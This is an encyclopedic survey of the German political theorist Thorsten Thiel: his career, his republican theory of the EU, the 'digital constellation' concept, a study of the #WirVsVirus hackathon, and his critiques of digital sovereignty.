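# Thorsten Thiel: career and main works on democracy, digital sovereignty and AI

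## From Aachen to Erfurt: Thiel's career and his early work on republicanism

Thorsten Thiel is a German political theorist who studies how digital technology changes democracy. Since October 2022 he has held the Professorship for Democracy Promotion and Digital Policy at the University of Erfurt, in the state of Thuringia. He came to digital politics from an older subject. His first book, which appeared in 2012, dealt with the European Union and with republicanism, the tradition in political theory that sees freedom as protection from arbitrary power, which citizens secure by taking part in government and contesting it. (The US party of that name has nothing to do with it.)

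### Career

Thiel studied political science, sociology, and economic and social history at RWTH Aachen, a technical university in western Germany. For his doctorate, he joined "Constitution Beyond the State", a research training group in Berlin. He was a member from 2006 to 2010, according to *Dr Thorsten Thiel*, his author profile at Internet Policy Review. His thesis dealt with the debate about democracy in the European Union. He received the degree from Aachen, and the bibliography of *Die Europäische Union* (2011), a book chapter he based partly on the thesis, lists it as a 2010 RWTH Aachen dissertation.

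Thiel did not study in Frankfurt but worked there after his doctorate. From 2010 to mid-2013 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the cluster of excellence "The Formation of Normative Orders" and part of the team of Nicole Deitelhoff, a scholar of international relations, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Vita & Research*.

Clusters of excellence are large research centres that German universities win in a national funding competition. The Frankfurt cluster, led by the philosopher Rainer Forst and the legal theorist Klaus Günther, brought together philosophers, lawyers, historians and political scientists to study normative orders. A normative order is a set of rules and institutions together with the justifications offered for them. A tax law, for instance, consists of rates and penalties, but also of the reasons legislators give for it, which taxpayers may find good or bad. The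 researchers studied how such orders arise, why people accept them, and what happens when people no longer do. Much of this work concerned politics beyond the nation state, where the number of rules is growing but no elected government is responsible for them. Thiel had just written a thesis on the legitimacy of EU rule, so the cluster was a natural place to continue his work.

In 2013 Thiel became coordinator of "Crises in a Globalised World", a research network of the Leibniz Association, which unites German research institutes outside the universities. He was also a fellow at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. He sat on the advisory and executive board of the German Political Science Association from 2012 to 2016, and in the winter of 2015/16 he was acting professor of political theory and the history of ideas in Trier. At the end of 2017 he moved to Berlin to lead the research group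 "Democracy and Digitalisation" at the Weizenbaum Institute, a centre for research on the networked society. There he and his colleagues developed the idea of a "digital constellation". He also wrote his essay on digital sovereignty with Julia Pohle during his years in Berlin.

Thiel was acting professor of comparative government at the University of Erfurt in the summer of 2021. He took up his present chair there, which the state of Thuringia funds, on 10 October 2022, according to the university's *May we introduce?*. He is now also Vice-Dean for Academic Affairs of his faculty. His most recent official biography, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society's *Thorsten Thiel, Dr*, lists him as an associate researcher at that institute and an academic advisory board member of the Institute for Democracy and Civil Society, a research institute in Jena. *Prof. Dr. Thorsten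 Thiel*, an entry from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, lists him as an associate researcher in its group "Technology, Power and Domination". He has also served in a working group on artificial intelligence at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities. In 2010 he co-founded Theorieblog, a German blog for political theory, and he served on its editorial board for many years.

### A republican view of the European Union

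Republican ideas developed in city-states, where citizens could meet in a square. Thiel begins the 2011 chapter by suspecting that such ideas may have little to offer a continental union beyond complaints that things used to be better. In the German debate, they had mainly been used to justify scepticism. Dieter Grimm, a constitutional lawyer, and Peter Graf Kielmansegg, a political scientist, held that the EU lacks a *demos*, a people that understands itself as one political community. They argued that because Europe has no common language and hardly any media that reach the whole continent, it lacks a working public sphere, meaning the media, places and practices through which citizens form and exchange political opinions. On this view, adding democratic institutions in Brussels would only weaken the democracies that already exist in the member states. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court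 adopted this position in its judgments on the Maastricht and Lisbon treaties.

Thiel accepts the criticism as a description but rejects the picture of politics behind it, in which a strong sense of community has to exist before public argument can follow. Anyone who starts from that picture has to see European integration as state-building and the EU as an unfinished state. The sceptics also defend a division of labour that no longer holds. Decisions in Europe already involve many levels of government, so the member states alone can no longer give them democratic legitimacy.

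His alternative, which he calls pluralist republicanism, combines the ideas of Hannah Arendt and Philip Pettit, whom most readers treat separately. Arendt, who wrote against the background of totalitarianism, held that the meaning of politics is freedom, and that freedom exists while people speak and act together in public. Pettit, an Irish philosopher who argues mainly with Anglo-American liberals, defines freedom as non-domination. A slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. But a law can interfere with people without dominating them if it is reliably guaranteed to respond to interests they can voice.

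Pettit thinks the two conceptions clash. He accuses Arendt of treating political activity as an end in itself, based on a doubtful view of human nature. Thiel calls this a distortion and tries to reconcile the two conceptions. He argues that Arendt's citizens have to meet as equals, which already excludes domination, and that Pettit's theory depends on political action more than Pettit admits, since no one can tell a free society from a benevolent hegemony unless people actually contest decisions.

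The point about Pettit is more interesting, and open to dispute. Pettit could reply that a secure right to object is enough, even if nobody uses it. Thiel does not think unused rights are enough. He reads apathy and retreat into private life as signs that domination has become possible, whereas many liberals read them as signs of contentment. Thiel's position therefore requires some way to tell discouraged citizens from satisfied ones, which the chapter does not provide.

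Combining Pettit and Arendt helps Thiel mostly with the design of institutions. Pettit is strong on courts, divided powers and procedures for appeal, but he offers little explanation of why people would bother to use them. Arendt wrote at length about how people form opinions together and what it is like to act politically, but her preferred institution, a system of citizens' councils, is hard to apply to the EU. Thiel calls for a constitution and a division of powers that give minorities a hearing even where they cannot win a vote, and for smaller settings (federal units, citizens' forums, associations) where people can experience politics directly. Above all, he wants decisions to remain open to challenge before, during and after they are made.

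Thiel therefore does not regard the EU as defective merely because it lacks a single constitutional text or a founding moment at which a people gave itself a constitution. The many forums, overlapping rules and forced compromises of European politics also give people opportunities to object. The EU's constitutional condition becomes deficient when people cannot use or further develop the rights it grants, or when rules entrench inequalities and leave no way to expose and change them.

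He takes the same approach to the "politicisation" of Europe. Political scientists at the time used the word for the growing left–right divide in the European Parliament, the transfer of contested policy fields to Brussels, or the arrival of campaign groups in EU decision-making. For Thiel, none of these is enough. In his view, an issue is political only when people argue about it in public and see the decision as one that could go another way. His argument depends on the assumption that citizens who see this openness will be more inclined to take part, and he concedes in a footnote that the theory behind this claim about human motivation is "very thin". He adds that republican ideas about expertise and policy results look naive. He does not answer his title question, whether the EU is a republican order. The theory yields a list of things to look for but doesn't set a threshold for counting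 an order as republican.

### Why opposition, and not only participation

The thesis became the book *Republikanismus und die Europäische Union* in 2012, and the word "opposition" began to appear in his titles in the years that followed. He wrote "Keine Widerrede" ("No Back Talk", 2014) with Deitelhoff, on opposition and deliberation in politics beyond the state. "Opposition verfassen" (2015) is about how republics establish counter-power.

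The reasons for this emphasis are clearest in Thiel's *Die Krise der Demokratie in Europa* (2015), a polemical essay about the scholars who study EU democracy. Thiel sorts them by whether they start from a standard of democracy or a description of the EU, and by whether they think democracy is for controlling elites or empowering citizens. Critics of the "democratic deficit" start from a standard and ask whether parliaments and courts can keep European elites in check. Grimm and his allies also start from a standard, but theirs is collective self-government. Giandomenico Majone and Andrew Moravcsik start from what the EU does and conclude that it can be legitimate without copying nation-state democracy, if it delivers good results and submits to checks afterwards. The last group, scholars of "governance", finds a new kind of democracy in the EU's practice of negotiating with civil society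 groups and experts.

Thiel thinks this debate has run out of new concepts, and that even the euro crisis and the Lisbon Treaty only led each camp to update its old diagnosis. This is a sweeping judgement on a large literature, and he admits to exaggerating for effect. He also makes an exception for Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that more representative European institutions could create the solidarity that sceptics say must come first. Thiel admires how Habermas connected philosophy with public debate, but disagrees with him on important details.

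Thiel's criticism of governance theories shows why participation alone does not satisfy him. These theories, he writes, tend to be elitist and to confuse participation with technocracy. When officials invite associations to comment on a draft, for example, everyone in the room takes part and the draft may well improve. But nobody there needs to stand for a different policy, and to a citizen outside, the outcome looks like the work of experts, with no choice in it. An organised opposition forces those in power to justify themselves and shows the public that another decision is available. If Thiel is right about motivation, this visible alternative is also what draws citizens into politics in the first place, so participation and opposition depend on each other. He therefore asks whether institutions can withstand and represent conflict, rather than whether conflict will eventually bind Europeans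 together, as some writers of the 1990s had hoped.

One difficulty is that some opponents want to leave or wreck a political order rather than keep it open. The 2011 chapter contains only a general condition, that dissent should not break the framework of the common political enterprise, and in the EU people are often fighting about that framework itself.

Thiel worked on republicanism with Christian Volk, another political theorist. The two had taught a seminar together in Frankfurt in 2011/12, and in 2016 they edited *Die Aktualität des Republikanismus*, a volume on the relevance of republicanism today. Their chapter in it, *Republikanismus des Dissenses* (2016), is named after their position, a republicanism of dissent. Volk had used the phrase since 2013 to distinguish his view from that of radical democrats such as Chantal Mouffe, who place conflict at the centre of democracy. He agreed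 with them that liberal democracies suffer from depoliticisation, but thought that radical democrats dangerously underrate institutions, which stabilise a political order and make participation possible. On this account, dissent needs institutions such as parliaments, courts and associations in order to last.

The chapter also draws a basic distinction between republicanism and liberalism. In a sentence quoted by the Swiss writer Gret Haller in *Aspekte des Europaeischen Republikanismus*, Thiel and Volk explain that republicans think about politics in terms of relations between people or groups in a political setting, rather than starting from the individual. This distinction is useful for understanding Thiel's later work. Faced with a new technology, a theorist who starts from relations will ask who gains power over whom and whether those under that power can challenge it, while one who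 starts from the individual will tend to ask how the technology affects a person's rights.

### The turn to digital politics

Thiel turned to digital topics in his teaching before he did in his publications. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Teaching*, a list of his seminars, includes a course on WikiLeaks that he taught with Deitelhoff and Christopher Daase in the summer of 2011. The course treated WikiLeaks as a case of rule and resistance in international relations. He taught a seminar on democracy in the age of the internet a year later, and one on political theory and digitalisation in Trier in 2015/16. His publications took up digital topics in 2014 with "Die Schönheit der Chance", an essay on utopias and the internet. He then wrote two articles on anonymity, one in 2016 on its place in the changing public sphere and one in 2017 on its relation to democracy.

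*Turnkey tyranny?* (2017) is about surveillance. Its title comes from Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who exposed mass surveillance in 2013, and describes an apparatus that a future government would only have to switch on. Thiel argues that state sovereignty eventually came back stronger than before. He starts with the old belief that states could not regulate the internet because users were anonymous, copies cost nothing, and data crossed borders easily. This belief overlooked indirect means of control, since a state can require filters or put pressure on the companies that carry and host the traffic.

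Commerce gave states much of their reason to intervene online. Online businesses depend on collecting data, and once the data exist, states want access to them. As more of the economy moves online, an internet failure becomes a security risk, which gives governments another reason to step in. Thiel's examples include Chinese censorship, Britain's blanket filtering and German pressure on Facebook over hate speech. He does not think anyone planned the result, but he thinks it has clear winners, who threaten to close the internet's open structure.

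Activists oppose them, and Thiel describes their resistance using a distinction from his Frankfurt colleagues. In *Opposition and dissidence*, Daase and Deitelhoff (2018) treat the two as modes of resistance against international rule. Opposition works within the established rules. For example, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, sends experts to commissions of inquiry, and other groups go to court or organise large demonstrations. Dissidence breaks the rules, by leaking documents, flooding a server with requests until it fails, or hacking. Thiel finds both growing at once in digital politics and helping each other, although one might expect activists to turn to dissidence after opposition has failed. Leaks draw attention to an issue, and the lawful groups use that attention and defend the leakers.

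Thiel sympathises with these activists but sees their weaknesses. They oppose state surveillance on principle and draw little distinction between authoritarian and liberal governments. When they criticise companies, they mostly talk about consumer protection and individual choice, although in Thiel's account the companies' demand for data is a main cause of the problem.

The chapter's finding about institutions ties it to his earlier work. Digital protest has considerable public approval, and its successes include the defeat of SOPA and PIPA, two US bills against online piracy, and of ACTA, an international agreement on counterfeiting and copyright. But approval usually doesn't turn into policy, because internet governance is scattered among technical bodies, companies, states and discussion forums such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum, and hardly any of them can both hear a demand and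 act on it. Activists do best in national politics and in the European Union. The EU therefore looks somewhat better in this comparison than it did to political theorists, who had long treated it as the problem case of democracy, because it at least has a parliament that can vote down a treaty.

Also in 2017, Thiel and Daniel Jacob published an edited volume on digitalisation and political theory. Thiel's contribution offers "republican perspectives" on the digital transformation and describes digitalisation as a context of political action. This is a broader view than that of *Turnkey tyranny?*, which treats the internet as a policy field in which governments, firms and activists fight over rules. As a context, digitalisation is the setting for political action of every kind, including action unrelated to internet policy.

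## The digital constellation: the research group in Berlin, 2017–2022

The group "Democracy and Digitalisation", which Thiel led in Berlin, studied how liberal societies shape and use digital technology and how that technology changes their democracies. Jeanette Hofmann, a political scientist who works on internet policy, was its principal investigator, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Democracy and Digitalization*. The group built its main concept partly on her 2019 article on "mediated democracy". Two other members, Sebastian Berg and Niklas Rakowski, co-wrote several of Thiel's texts from this period.

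The group worked in three areas. In the first, political participation, its members studied how government regulation and new forms of organising outside parliament change what citizens can do together. In the second, the public sphere, they studied private global platforms, whose algorithms sort information, and the means democracies have to set up publics of their own. The third, law and domination, covered basic rights such as privacy and freedom of assembly, whose meaning may shift when people meet online and leave data behind. Each project was meant to combine democratic theory with empirical research.

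### The concept

Berg and Thiel (2019) used the phrase "digital constellation" in the title of an article on resistance, *Widerstand und die Formierung von Ordnung in der digitalen Konstellation*. Theorists of digital resistance had mostly discussed hacking as civil disobedience. Berg and Thiel added protest over internet policy and the building of alternative infrastructures. Berg, Rakowski and Thiel (2020) then gave a full account of the concept in *The Digital Constellation*.

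They start by criticising their own discipline, political science, for reducing digitalisation to the internet, and the internet to a network that connects people. Political scientists then asked whether these connections help or harm democracy. Their answers were hopeful in the 1990s and during the Arab Spring, and gloomier once they turned to filter bubbles and fake news. They hardly discussed automation and machine learning.

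Sociologists and lawyers took a wider view, and Berg and colleagues review five German-language books to see what political scientists can learn from them. The sociologist Armin Nassehi, for example, asks which social problem digitalisation solves. He answers that modern society was complex and full of hidden regularities long before computers, and that digital data make these patterns visible. Thomas Vesting, a legal scholar, thinks computer networks are creating a new culture without a centre, and wants democracy to adapt by relying less on parties.

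Berg and colleagues agree that digitalisation changes a whole society, but they object that all five books treat politics as a by-product. Vesting sees politics as reflecting a change of media, while Nassehi doubts that political institutions can steer a complex society at all. Berg and colleagues reply that political theory has to assume that people acting together can shape social conditions to some degree. This is a weak argument against Nassehi, since a discipline's need for an assumption doesn't make it true. The article's examples of politics changing how people use a technology are better evidence.

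The "digital constellation" is their term for the conditions of politics in a society that uses digital technology throughout. They take the word from Theodor W. Adorno and Jürgen Habermas. Adorno used it for a way of thinking that arranges several concepts around an object instead of deducing each step from the last. Habermas wrote in the late 1990s about a "postnational constellation", in which globalisation was undermining the conditions under which democracy had developed in nation states. The idea closely parallels Thiel's work on the EU, where he also thought that theorists were applying old concepts to changed conditions.

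To analyse the constellation, Berg and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Properties** are what digital technology has in common across its uses. Once something exists as digital data, people can archive it, send it through networks and process it with algorithms.
- **Affordances** are possibilities for action that a technology offers its users without forcing them to take them. They depend on the user and the situation as well as on the device. Berg and colleagues are mainly interested in affordances that many people have taken up in similar ways, so that a common practice develops. Their example is many-to-many communication.
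- **Social configurations** are the fairly stable structures that result when technical features and political dynamics have become firmly linked. The platform economy in its present form is one.

The messages in a messaging service, for example, are data, and their properties are that phones can store them, servers can pass them on to hundreds of people at once, and software can sort them. If parents at a school use a group chat to organise a protest against the school's closure, and parents elsewhere copy them, they have taken up an affordance. The software did not force them to, as other people use the same service only for holiday photos. After some years, the town's parties and clubs may assume that everyone is in such chats. Residents who are not will then miss meetings, and the company that owns the service will decide how large a group can be. At that point the service has become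 part of the social configuration. Society can also shape the service, for instance if parliament requires the company to accept messages from competing services.

The properties don't lead directly to the result, because at the middle level people first have to notice a possibility and make use of it. A technological determinist would leave out this level and predict from the properties alone that networks make politics more equal, or more polarised. Berg and colleagues mention micro-targeting, the tailoring of political messages to small groups of voters using data about them. It has developed differently in the United States and Germany, which they attribute to political culture, the behaviour of elites and the law.

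Technology's properties make some actions easier and others harder before anyone has formed an intention. A chat, for example, usually leaves a transcript whether or not the people in it wanted one, unlike a conversation on a street corner. This counts against the view that technology is a neutral tool and only its users' intentions matter.

### Representation, and what the concept explains

Berg and colleagues test the approach on political representation. In one familiar development, parties and movements such as the Pirate Party and Italy's Five Star Movement use digital networks to let supporters join in with little effort. Citizens come to expect this, and traditional hierarchical parties then look slow.

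The "analytics turn" is less visible. Campaigns collect large amounts of data on citizens, use it to build profiles, and adjust what politicians say and do. Citizens can then influence politics without expressing an opinion, which the political scientist David Karpf calls "passive democratic feedback". Here the property is data that can be archived and processed, the affordance is profiling, and the social configuration includes campaigns that depend on profiling.

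Berg and colleagues think the two developments reward the same style of politics, although one relies on citizens speaking up and the other on data about their behaviour. In both, politicians compete to reproduce a popular will that seems directly available in digital form. This favours populists and weakens the case for parliaments, where representatives are supposed to argue over differences rather than simply copy preferences. The advertising-funded platform economy stabilises the pattern. Technology alone is not to blame, because citizens were already dissatisfied with representation, which gave the new methods much of their appeal.

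That is a substantial claim, though it is unclear how much of it comes from the three levels. They organize observations but give no rule for predicting which affordances people will take up. It is also hard to think of a result that would contradict them. If a technology changes politics, a researcher can describe the change level by level, and if it does not, the researcher can attribute this to law or culture.

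Berg and colleagues concede part of this in advance by calling their proposal "less than a comprehensive theory of the digital society", though they want it to offer more than earlier internet research. Looking back on five years of work, the Weizenbaum Institute likewise called the concept an "epistemological guide". In September 2022 the group held its final workshop, on the uses of the concept, with scholars from several disciplines. The political theorists Brumme and Rudolf (2022) list the 2020 article among the works that have accelerated basic thinking about the digital in their field. In doing so, they recognise the article but do not judge whether the concept explains anything.

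The special issue "Political Theory of the Digital Constellation", which Thiel edited with Berg and Daniel Staemmler in 2022, fits this modest reading. According to CAIS's *Political Theory of the Digital Constellation*, it grew out of a working group that Staemmler, then at the Freie Universität Berlin, and Berg had organised to open up digitalisation research to political theory. The fourteen contributions cover subjects as different as secret services, health markets and election campaigns, and explain them mainly through the theories of thinkers from Bourdieu to Rawls. The concept of the constellation adds a shared set of questions about which features of the technology matter, what people do with them, and how politics shapes them in turn. Its value as a guide depends on whether it helps researchers find things they would otherwise have missed.

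### The hackathon #WirVsVirus

A study of a German government hackathon is a good source of such findings. At a hackathon, teams spend a day or two building prototypes, usually of software. Civic hackathons do this for public purposes. #WirVsVirus ("We versus Virus") took place online from 20 to 22 March 2020, in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Eight civic tech organisations, which develop technology for citizens and their dealings with government, started it after a Twitter conversation on 15 March. By 18 March they had a name and the backing of the Federal Chancellery. OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory for innovation in government, counts 26,581 participants, while the Hertie School, a Berlin university, puts the number at about 28,000.

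*Civic Hackathons und der Formwandel der Demokratie* (2021), which Thiel wrote with Berg, Clute-Simon and two other colleagues, examined the event. The revised and extended English version, *Innovating Democracy?* (2023), draws on documents and videos, interviews with seven people, and the raw data of a survey that 1,022 participants and mentors had completed for the organisers. Two interviewees came from the organising initiatives, two from the Chancellery and two from projects, and one had been a juror.

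Earlier researchers had mostly asked how many people such events include. The new study examines who gets to speak for whom. It uses Michael Saward's theory of the "representative claim", according to which representation also happens outside elections. Someone presents a person or group as standing for others, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. The researchers call the two sides claim-making and claim-taking. At the start of #WirVsVirus, the civic tech initiatives presented themselves as representatives of a civil society that wanted to help in the crisis, and the government, as the audience, accepted this claim. Trust and existing contacts between the Chancellery and the Berlin civic tech scene were decisive, so other groups could not easily repeat this success.

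During the event, almost anyone with an internet connection could make claims. People and ministries submitted more than 2,000 problems. The organisers considered 809 of these and grouped them into 48 "challenges", for which teams produced around 1,500 proposals. Fewer people could accept claims. About 700 mentors, experts and ministry staff appointed by the organisers cut the proposals to 197, and a jury of 48 was then asked for its favourites. Twenty projects won. The organisers had planned a public vote but dropped it when participants objected that well-known competitors would have an advantage. Citizens could therefore make proposals, and others spoke in their name, but they had no part in the decision.

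The software also had an influence. Participants worked on Slack, a team messaging service that divides conversations into channels, so each team could concentrate on its own task but saw little of what the others were doing and had no obvious place to discuss the pandemic as a whole. At a physical hackathon, people can at least see what other teams are working on. Following Hofmann, the researchers treat such infrastructure as a space of possibility that is never neutral. The required two-minute video also favoured small technical fixes that were easy to show.

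The team behind Ich bin kein Virus ("I Am Not a Virus") proposed a platform where people could report and discuss racism connected with Covid-19. The project was eliminated in the first round. The team complained internally that the criteria and the committees were not diverse enough, but got no response. The organisers promised more diverse committees only after the team criticised the event through the popular Twitter account of an activist collective. The juror told the researchers that, with the Chancellery involved, one perhaps avoids drawing attention to the most controversial things.

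The researchers conclude that the hackathon only partly kept its promise of participation. They recommend a citizens' council alongside the expert jury, more exchange between projects, and formal ways to object to decisions. Thiel made this last demand of the EU as well.

Seven interviews are a thin basis, especially as only two interviewees belonged to project teams, and one of those teams had a grievance. Most survey participants remembered the work as an experience of solidarity. The researchers also did not judge the quality of the projects, which a government in an emergency might reasonably care about most. Still, anyone can check the finding about decisions against the selection procedure, whatever participants felt. The digital constellation should help researchers notice things like the point about Slack, but Saward's theory and the rules of the competition explain more of the result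 than the software does.

### Social media and the public sphere

Thiel turned from a single event to the public sphere as a whole in "Social Media and the Digital Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere", an article written with the sociologist Philipp Staab and published in *Theory, Culture & Society* in 2022. According to the group's announcement of the paper (*Artikel*, Weizenbaum Institute), the article examines how far Habermas's theory needs revision in view of the digital constellation.

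In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), Habermas described how private citizens of the eighteenth century began to debate public affairs in coffee houses, salons and newspapers. He argued that commercial mass media later turned this public into an audience of consumers. Staab and Thiel keep the idea that changes in the economy and the media can transform the public sphere, and apply it to digital capitalism.

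Before the article, Staab and Thiel published a German essay, *Privatisierung ohne Privatismus. Soziale Medien im digitalen Strukturwandel der Öffentlichkeit* (2021). Its main title, "privatisation without privatism", suggests where they depart from Habermas. Privatism is the retreat of citizens into family, career and consumption. Social media companies have privatised the places of public debate, but they earn money when users post, comment and react, so they have no interest in a silent audience. The 2020 article already makes a similar point when it describes the digital view of voters as one that treats them as instruments but does not make them passive.

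This would complicate Thiel's earlier republicanism, in which he read apathy as a sign that domination had become possible. If companies can profit from active users and still set all the rules, then users' activity doesn't prove that they are free, and a theorist has to look at who controls the conditions under which people speak.

In the same issue of the journal, Habermas (2022) updated his own theory in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation of the Political Public Sphere*. The article extends his 1962 study's account of the media to digitalisation, after long preliminary sections on deliberation and on what keeps democracies stable under capitalism. Review of Democracy's *Digital Fragmentation. Habermas on the New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (2023) reviews his book on the same theme. It summarises his main thesis as the claim that a public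 sphere shaped largely by social media harms democracy, at least in its present form. It also asks how far Habermas's own theory of deliberative democracy needs revision, a question close to the one Staab and Thiel had asked.

### The public as an infrastructure

Thiel returned to the question of control after his move to Erfurt. In an interview for Aarhus University's *Thorsten Thiel*, he says that understanding the public as an infrastructure is one of the most urgent tasks for democratic theory. Theorists usually picture the public as an actor that confronts the state, or as an abstract sphere in which discourses take place. Thiel does not reject these pictures but finds them incomplete, because people also need an infrastructure to speak through, which someone builds and runs.

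This was also true of printing presses and broadcasting towers, but Thiel raises it now because digital infrastructures are much easier to change. A company can alter overnight which posts millions of people see, while nobody could rebuild a postal system that quickly. This gives those who control the infrastructure more power, but also makes their power easier to notice. Thiel wants citizens to realise that their digital surroundings could be different and that people are constantly reshaping them. In his work on Europe, he had already treated this kind of awareness as a condition of politics.

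The interview does not settle who should own such an infrastructure. Leaving it to companies would keep the problem that Staab and Thiel describe, and a state network would give the government control of the opposition's meeting place. Berg and Staemmler had looked at a way to avoid both problems in an essay on Mastodon, a social network of many independently run servers. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's summary, they argue that building a digital infrastructure is a way of founding an institution, so theorists can ask how democratic it is, as they would with a parliament or a court.

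## Digital sovereignty: the essay with Julia Pohle and what followed

European governments want Europe to have more control over digital infrastructure, and they call this aim digital sovereignty. The term refers to the claimed ability of states, companies or individuals to determine their own course in digital matters. In July 2020 the German government announced that it would make digital sovereignty a "leitmotiv of European digital policy". That December Thiel and Julia Pohle published an essay on where the term comes from and how people use it.

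Pohle works on digital policy, internet governance and digital geopolitics, and holds a doctorate in communication studies. She is deputy director of the Centre Marc Bloch, a Franco-German research centre in Berlin, and leads a project at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, according to her speaker profile for re:publica, a German conference on digital society. In 2019, she and Thiel wrote a German book chapter on the "genealogy" of the tension between digital networks and sovereignty. Their English essay, *Digital sovereignty*, appeared in Internet Policy Review in 2020 and was republished in the collection *Practicing Sovereignty* in 2021. A Spanish version followed in 2022.

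### How sovereignty came back

Pohle and Thiel begin with the sixteenth-century French political philosopher Jean Bodin, who defined sovereignty as the ruler's authority to make final decisions. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that this authority belonged to the people. Over time, sovereignty became associated with democracy, the rule of law and a fixed territory. Today it means that a state is independent of other states and holds supreme power at home. Both depend on territory, since a government can enforce its decisions only where its courts and police can act.

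In the 1990s many scholars thought sovereignty was losing importance, and the internet seemed to confirm this. Cyber exceptionalists held that the digital world differs so much from the physical one that it needs its own rules. Their best-known text is John Perry Barlow's "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" (1996). They also believed that states could not regulate the internet and that legislators are slower than engineers. Thiel had disputed the first claim in his 2017 chapter on surveillance. Pohle and Thiel answer that the internet never developed outside the law and could not have developed without markets, regulation and public research. Companies then built closed services, which created many points where someone could observe or block traffic.

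The other challenge, multi-stakeholder internet governance, was less hostile to states. Its supporters wanted everyone affected by the internet (engineers, companies, civil society groups, governments) to run it together by consensus, with each state as one participant among many. Some governments preferred binding decisions in state-controlled international institutions. The supporters also struggled to coordinate many parallel processes, and their topics became more political. Pohle and Thiel conclude that the model works for non-binding coordination but will not replace decisions by states.

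Pohle and Thiel give two reasons for the return of sovereignty. The first is the power of platform companies, many of which they call "quasi-sovereign". These firms organise markets and public communication and interfere in matters that states regard as their own, yet citizens can hardly hold them to account through elections or parliaments.

The second reason is the Snowden revelations of 2013. Pohle and Thiel find the reaction of governments "slightly paradoxical". Snowden had shown what happens when intelligence services and technology companies accumulate power over data, so one might have expected criticism of such concentrations of power in general. Governments instead used the scandal to demand exclusive national control over communications and data.

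### Three kinds of claim

Pohle and Thiel sort the demands for digital sovereignty by whose self-determination they are meant to serve. The most prominent demands concern states. China was the first country to develop a doctrine of state digital sovereignty, which Russia and other authoritarian states adapted. Western governments also wanted control over networks, mostly for security. The essay's European example is "Schengen routing", a proposal by Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest internet provider, to keep traffic between European users on routes inside Europe. Without such a rule, an email from Hamburg to Lyon may travel through an exchange in New York, where a foreign intelligence service can copy it. The plan failed for lack of political support, and it would have done little for people whose email provider stores their messages in the United States.

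Other demands concern the economy. France and Germany announced Gaia-X in 2019 to give customers an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft that respected European data protection. It would connect small and medium-sized European cloud providers through a shared standard. Critics called it overambitious and too dependent on the state before it had started. Politicians and scholars in India and other emerging economies justify similar measures as a defence against "digital colonialism", while American officials and companies tend to call them "digital protectionism".

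Claims on behalf of individuals are especially common in Germany. Here sovereignty means that people can make conscious, independent decisions about the technology they use, and it has nothing to do with territory. Some measures deal with the technology itself, such as encryption, but most aim to improve digital literacy. The essay cites a German research ministry fund called "Human-Technology-Interaction for Digital Sovereignty", which defines literacy as both skill in using devices and critical engagement with technology and one's own data. Activists also speak of users' sovereignty, but they want people to understand the power of both states and companies, and to use open software and encryption to free themselves from it. Pohle and Thiel are wary of the official version because it often treats citizens as mere consumers.

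The three kinds of claim can conflict within a single measure, such as data localisation, the requirement to store or process data inside a country. Suppose a government orders hospitals to keep patient records on domestic servers. Foreign intelligence services will find the records harder to reach, which serves the state's claim and also protects patients, and domestic data centres will gain customers. But domestic police and intelligence services may find the records easier to obtain. Pohle and Thiel mention a common suspicion, seldom stated openly, that such access is one of the motives behind these laws. Whether patients gain therefore depends on how well courts and parliaments control the domestic authorities.

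### What the term does

Pohle and Thiel conclude that digital sovereignty is a "discursive practice in politics and policy" more than a legal or organisational concept. They mean that scholars learn more from studying who uses the term, and for what purpose, than from looking for its correct definition. Claims to digital sovereignty mostly express aspirations and rarely refer to existing instruments. An interior ministry, a cloud company and a consumer association can all support digital sovereignty while wanting different things. In Europe, people use the term as shorthand for an orderly, secure digital world that is true to European values, and they expect digital sovereignty to solve problems of individual rights, security, law enforcement and competition at once.

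The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* (2026) concedes that the term is so vague that politicians could use it to justify nearly any digital policy. It still rejects the view that the term is an empty buzzword, because the term makes people notice that digital infrastructure is a political matter, as Thiel wants citizens to do.

The essay ends by warning that the term, though vague, can have practical effects. A state that wants to direct digital traffic has to build the means to observe it and intervene in it. Strengthening digital sovereignty can therefore mean "creating infrastructures of control and (possible) manipulation". Many democratic governments say they will tame the big technology companies by subjecting them to democratic sovereignty. Pohle and Thiel reply that this isn't enough, because someone then has to control the government. They call for procedures that open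 sovereign power to public scrutiny but do not propose any. Thiel does make fairly specific demands of this kind in his work on the EU and on hackathons.

### Thiel's sharper objection

Thiel had been blunter on his own a few weeks before the joint essay, when *Gewollte Kontrolle?* (Thiel, 2020) called the revival of sovereignty "so falsch wie unnötig" (as wrong as it is unnecessary). He objects to sovereignty as the remedy, but does not dispute that Europe is dependent. He lists the power of platform companies, the concentration of cables, software and patents in a few hands, the unequal influence of states on technological development, and the habits of people who can no longer imagine a day without their devices.

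Thiel argues that sovereignty has historically meant answering the uncertainties of a pluralist society with centralised power. Anyone who demands digital sovereignty therefore has to set up structures of control first and can make them democratic only later, if at all. For example, a government that wants to protect public debate from foreign disinformation first needs the power to monitor and remove posts. Thiel adds that the narrower talk of sovereignty between 2000 and 2010 already helped create more points at which states and private parties could intervene.

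This is convincing as a description of a danger, but Thiel presents it as nearly inevitable. Legislators often create a power and the limits on it in the same statute. To support the stronger claim, Thiel would have to show that appeals to sovereignty lead legislators to leave the limits out.

He also finds it odd to speak of European sovereignty, since the European project grew out of a wish to overcome national sovereignty. He says Germany leads the debate and that its position papers blur the line between Germany and Europe. Other member states may therefore see what Germans consider a plan for democracy as a bid for hegemony. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, by contrast describes Germany as "long reluctant to embrace the idea". Both accounts may be right if German officials were more willing to write about digital sovereignty than to fund it.

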